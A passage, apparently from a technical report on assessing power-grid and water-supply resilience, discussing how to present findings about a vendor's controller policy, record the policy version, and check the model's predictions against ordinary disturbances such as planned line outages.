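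| Any interruption to the water supply lasts at most four hours | No, provided that the tank is full and crews restore power within ten hours | Tank capacity and repair records |

The second row gives the action at which the result changes, 20 MW, instead of a probability that nobody can justify. A vendor can compare its controller with this figure without revealing the network, and a planner can see what to ask. The first row is useful even if nothing is known about the controller, because it identifies a weakness that no software update can fix.

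The report should also state which version of the policy the modeller used and that the second finding no longer applies once the vendor installs a different version. The modeller can publish a prediction of the flows and the controller's actions before the next ordinary disturbance, such as a planned line outage. If the prediction is wrong for a mild event, the estimates for severe events need revision.
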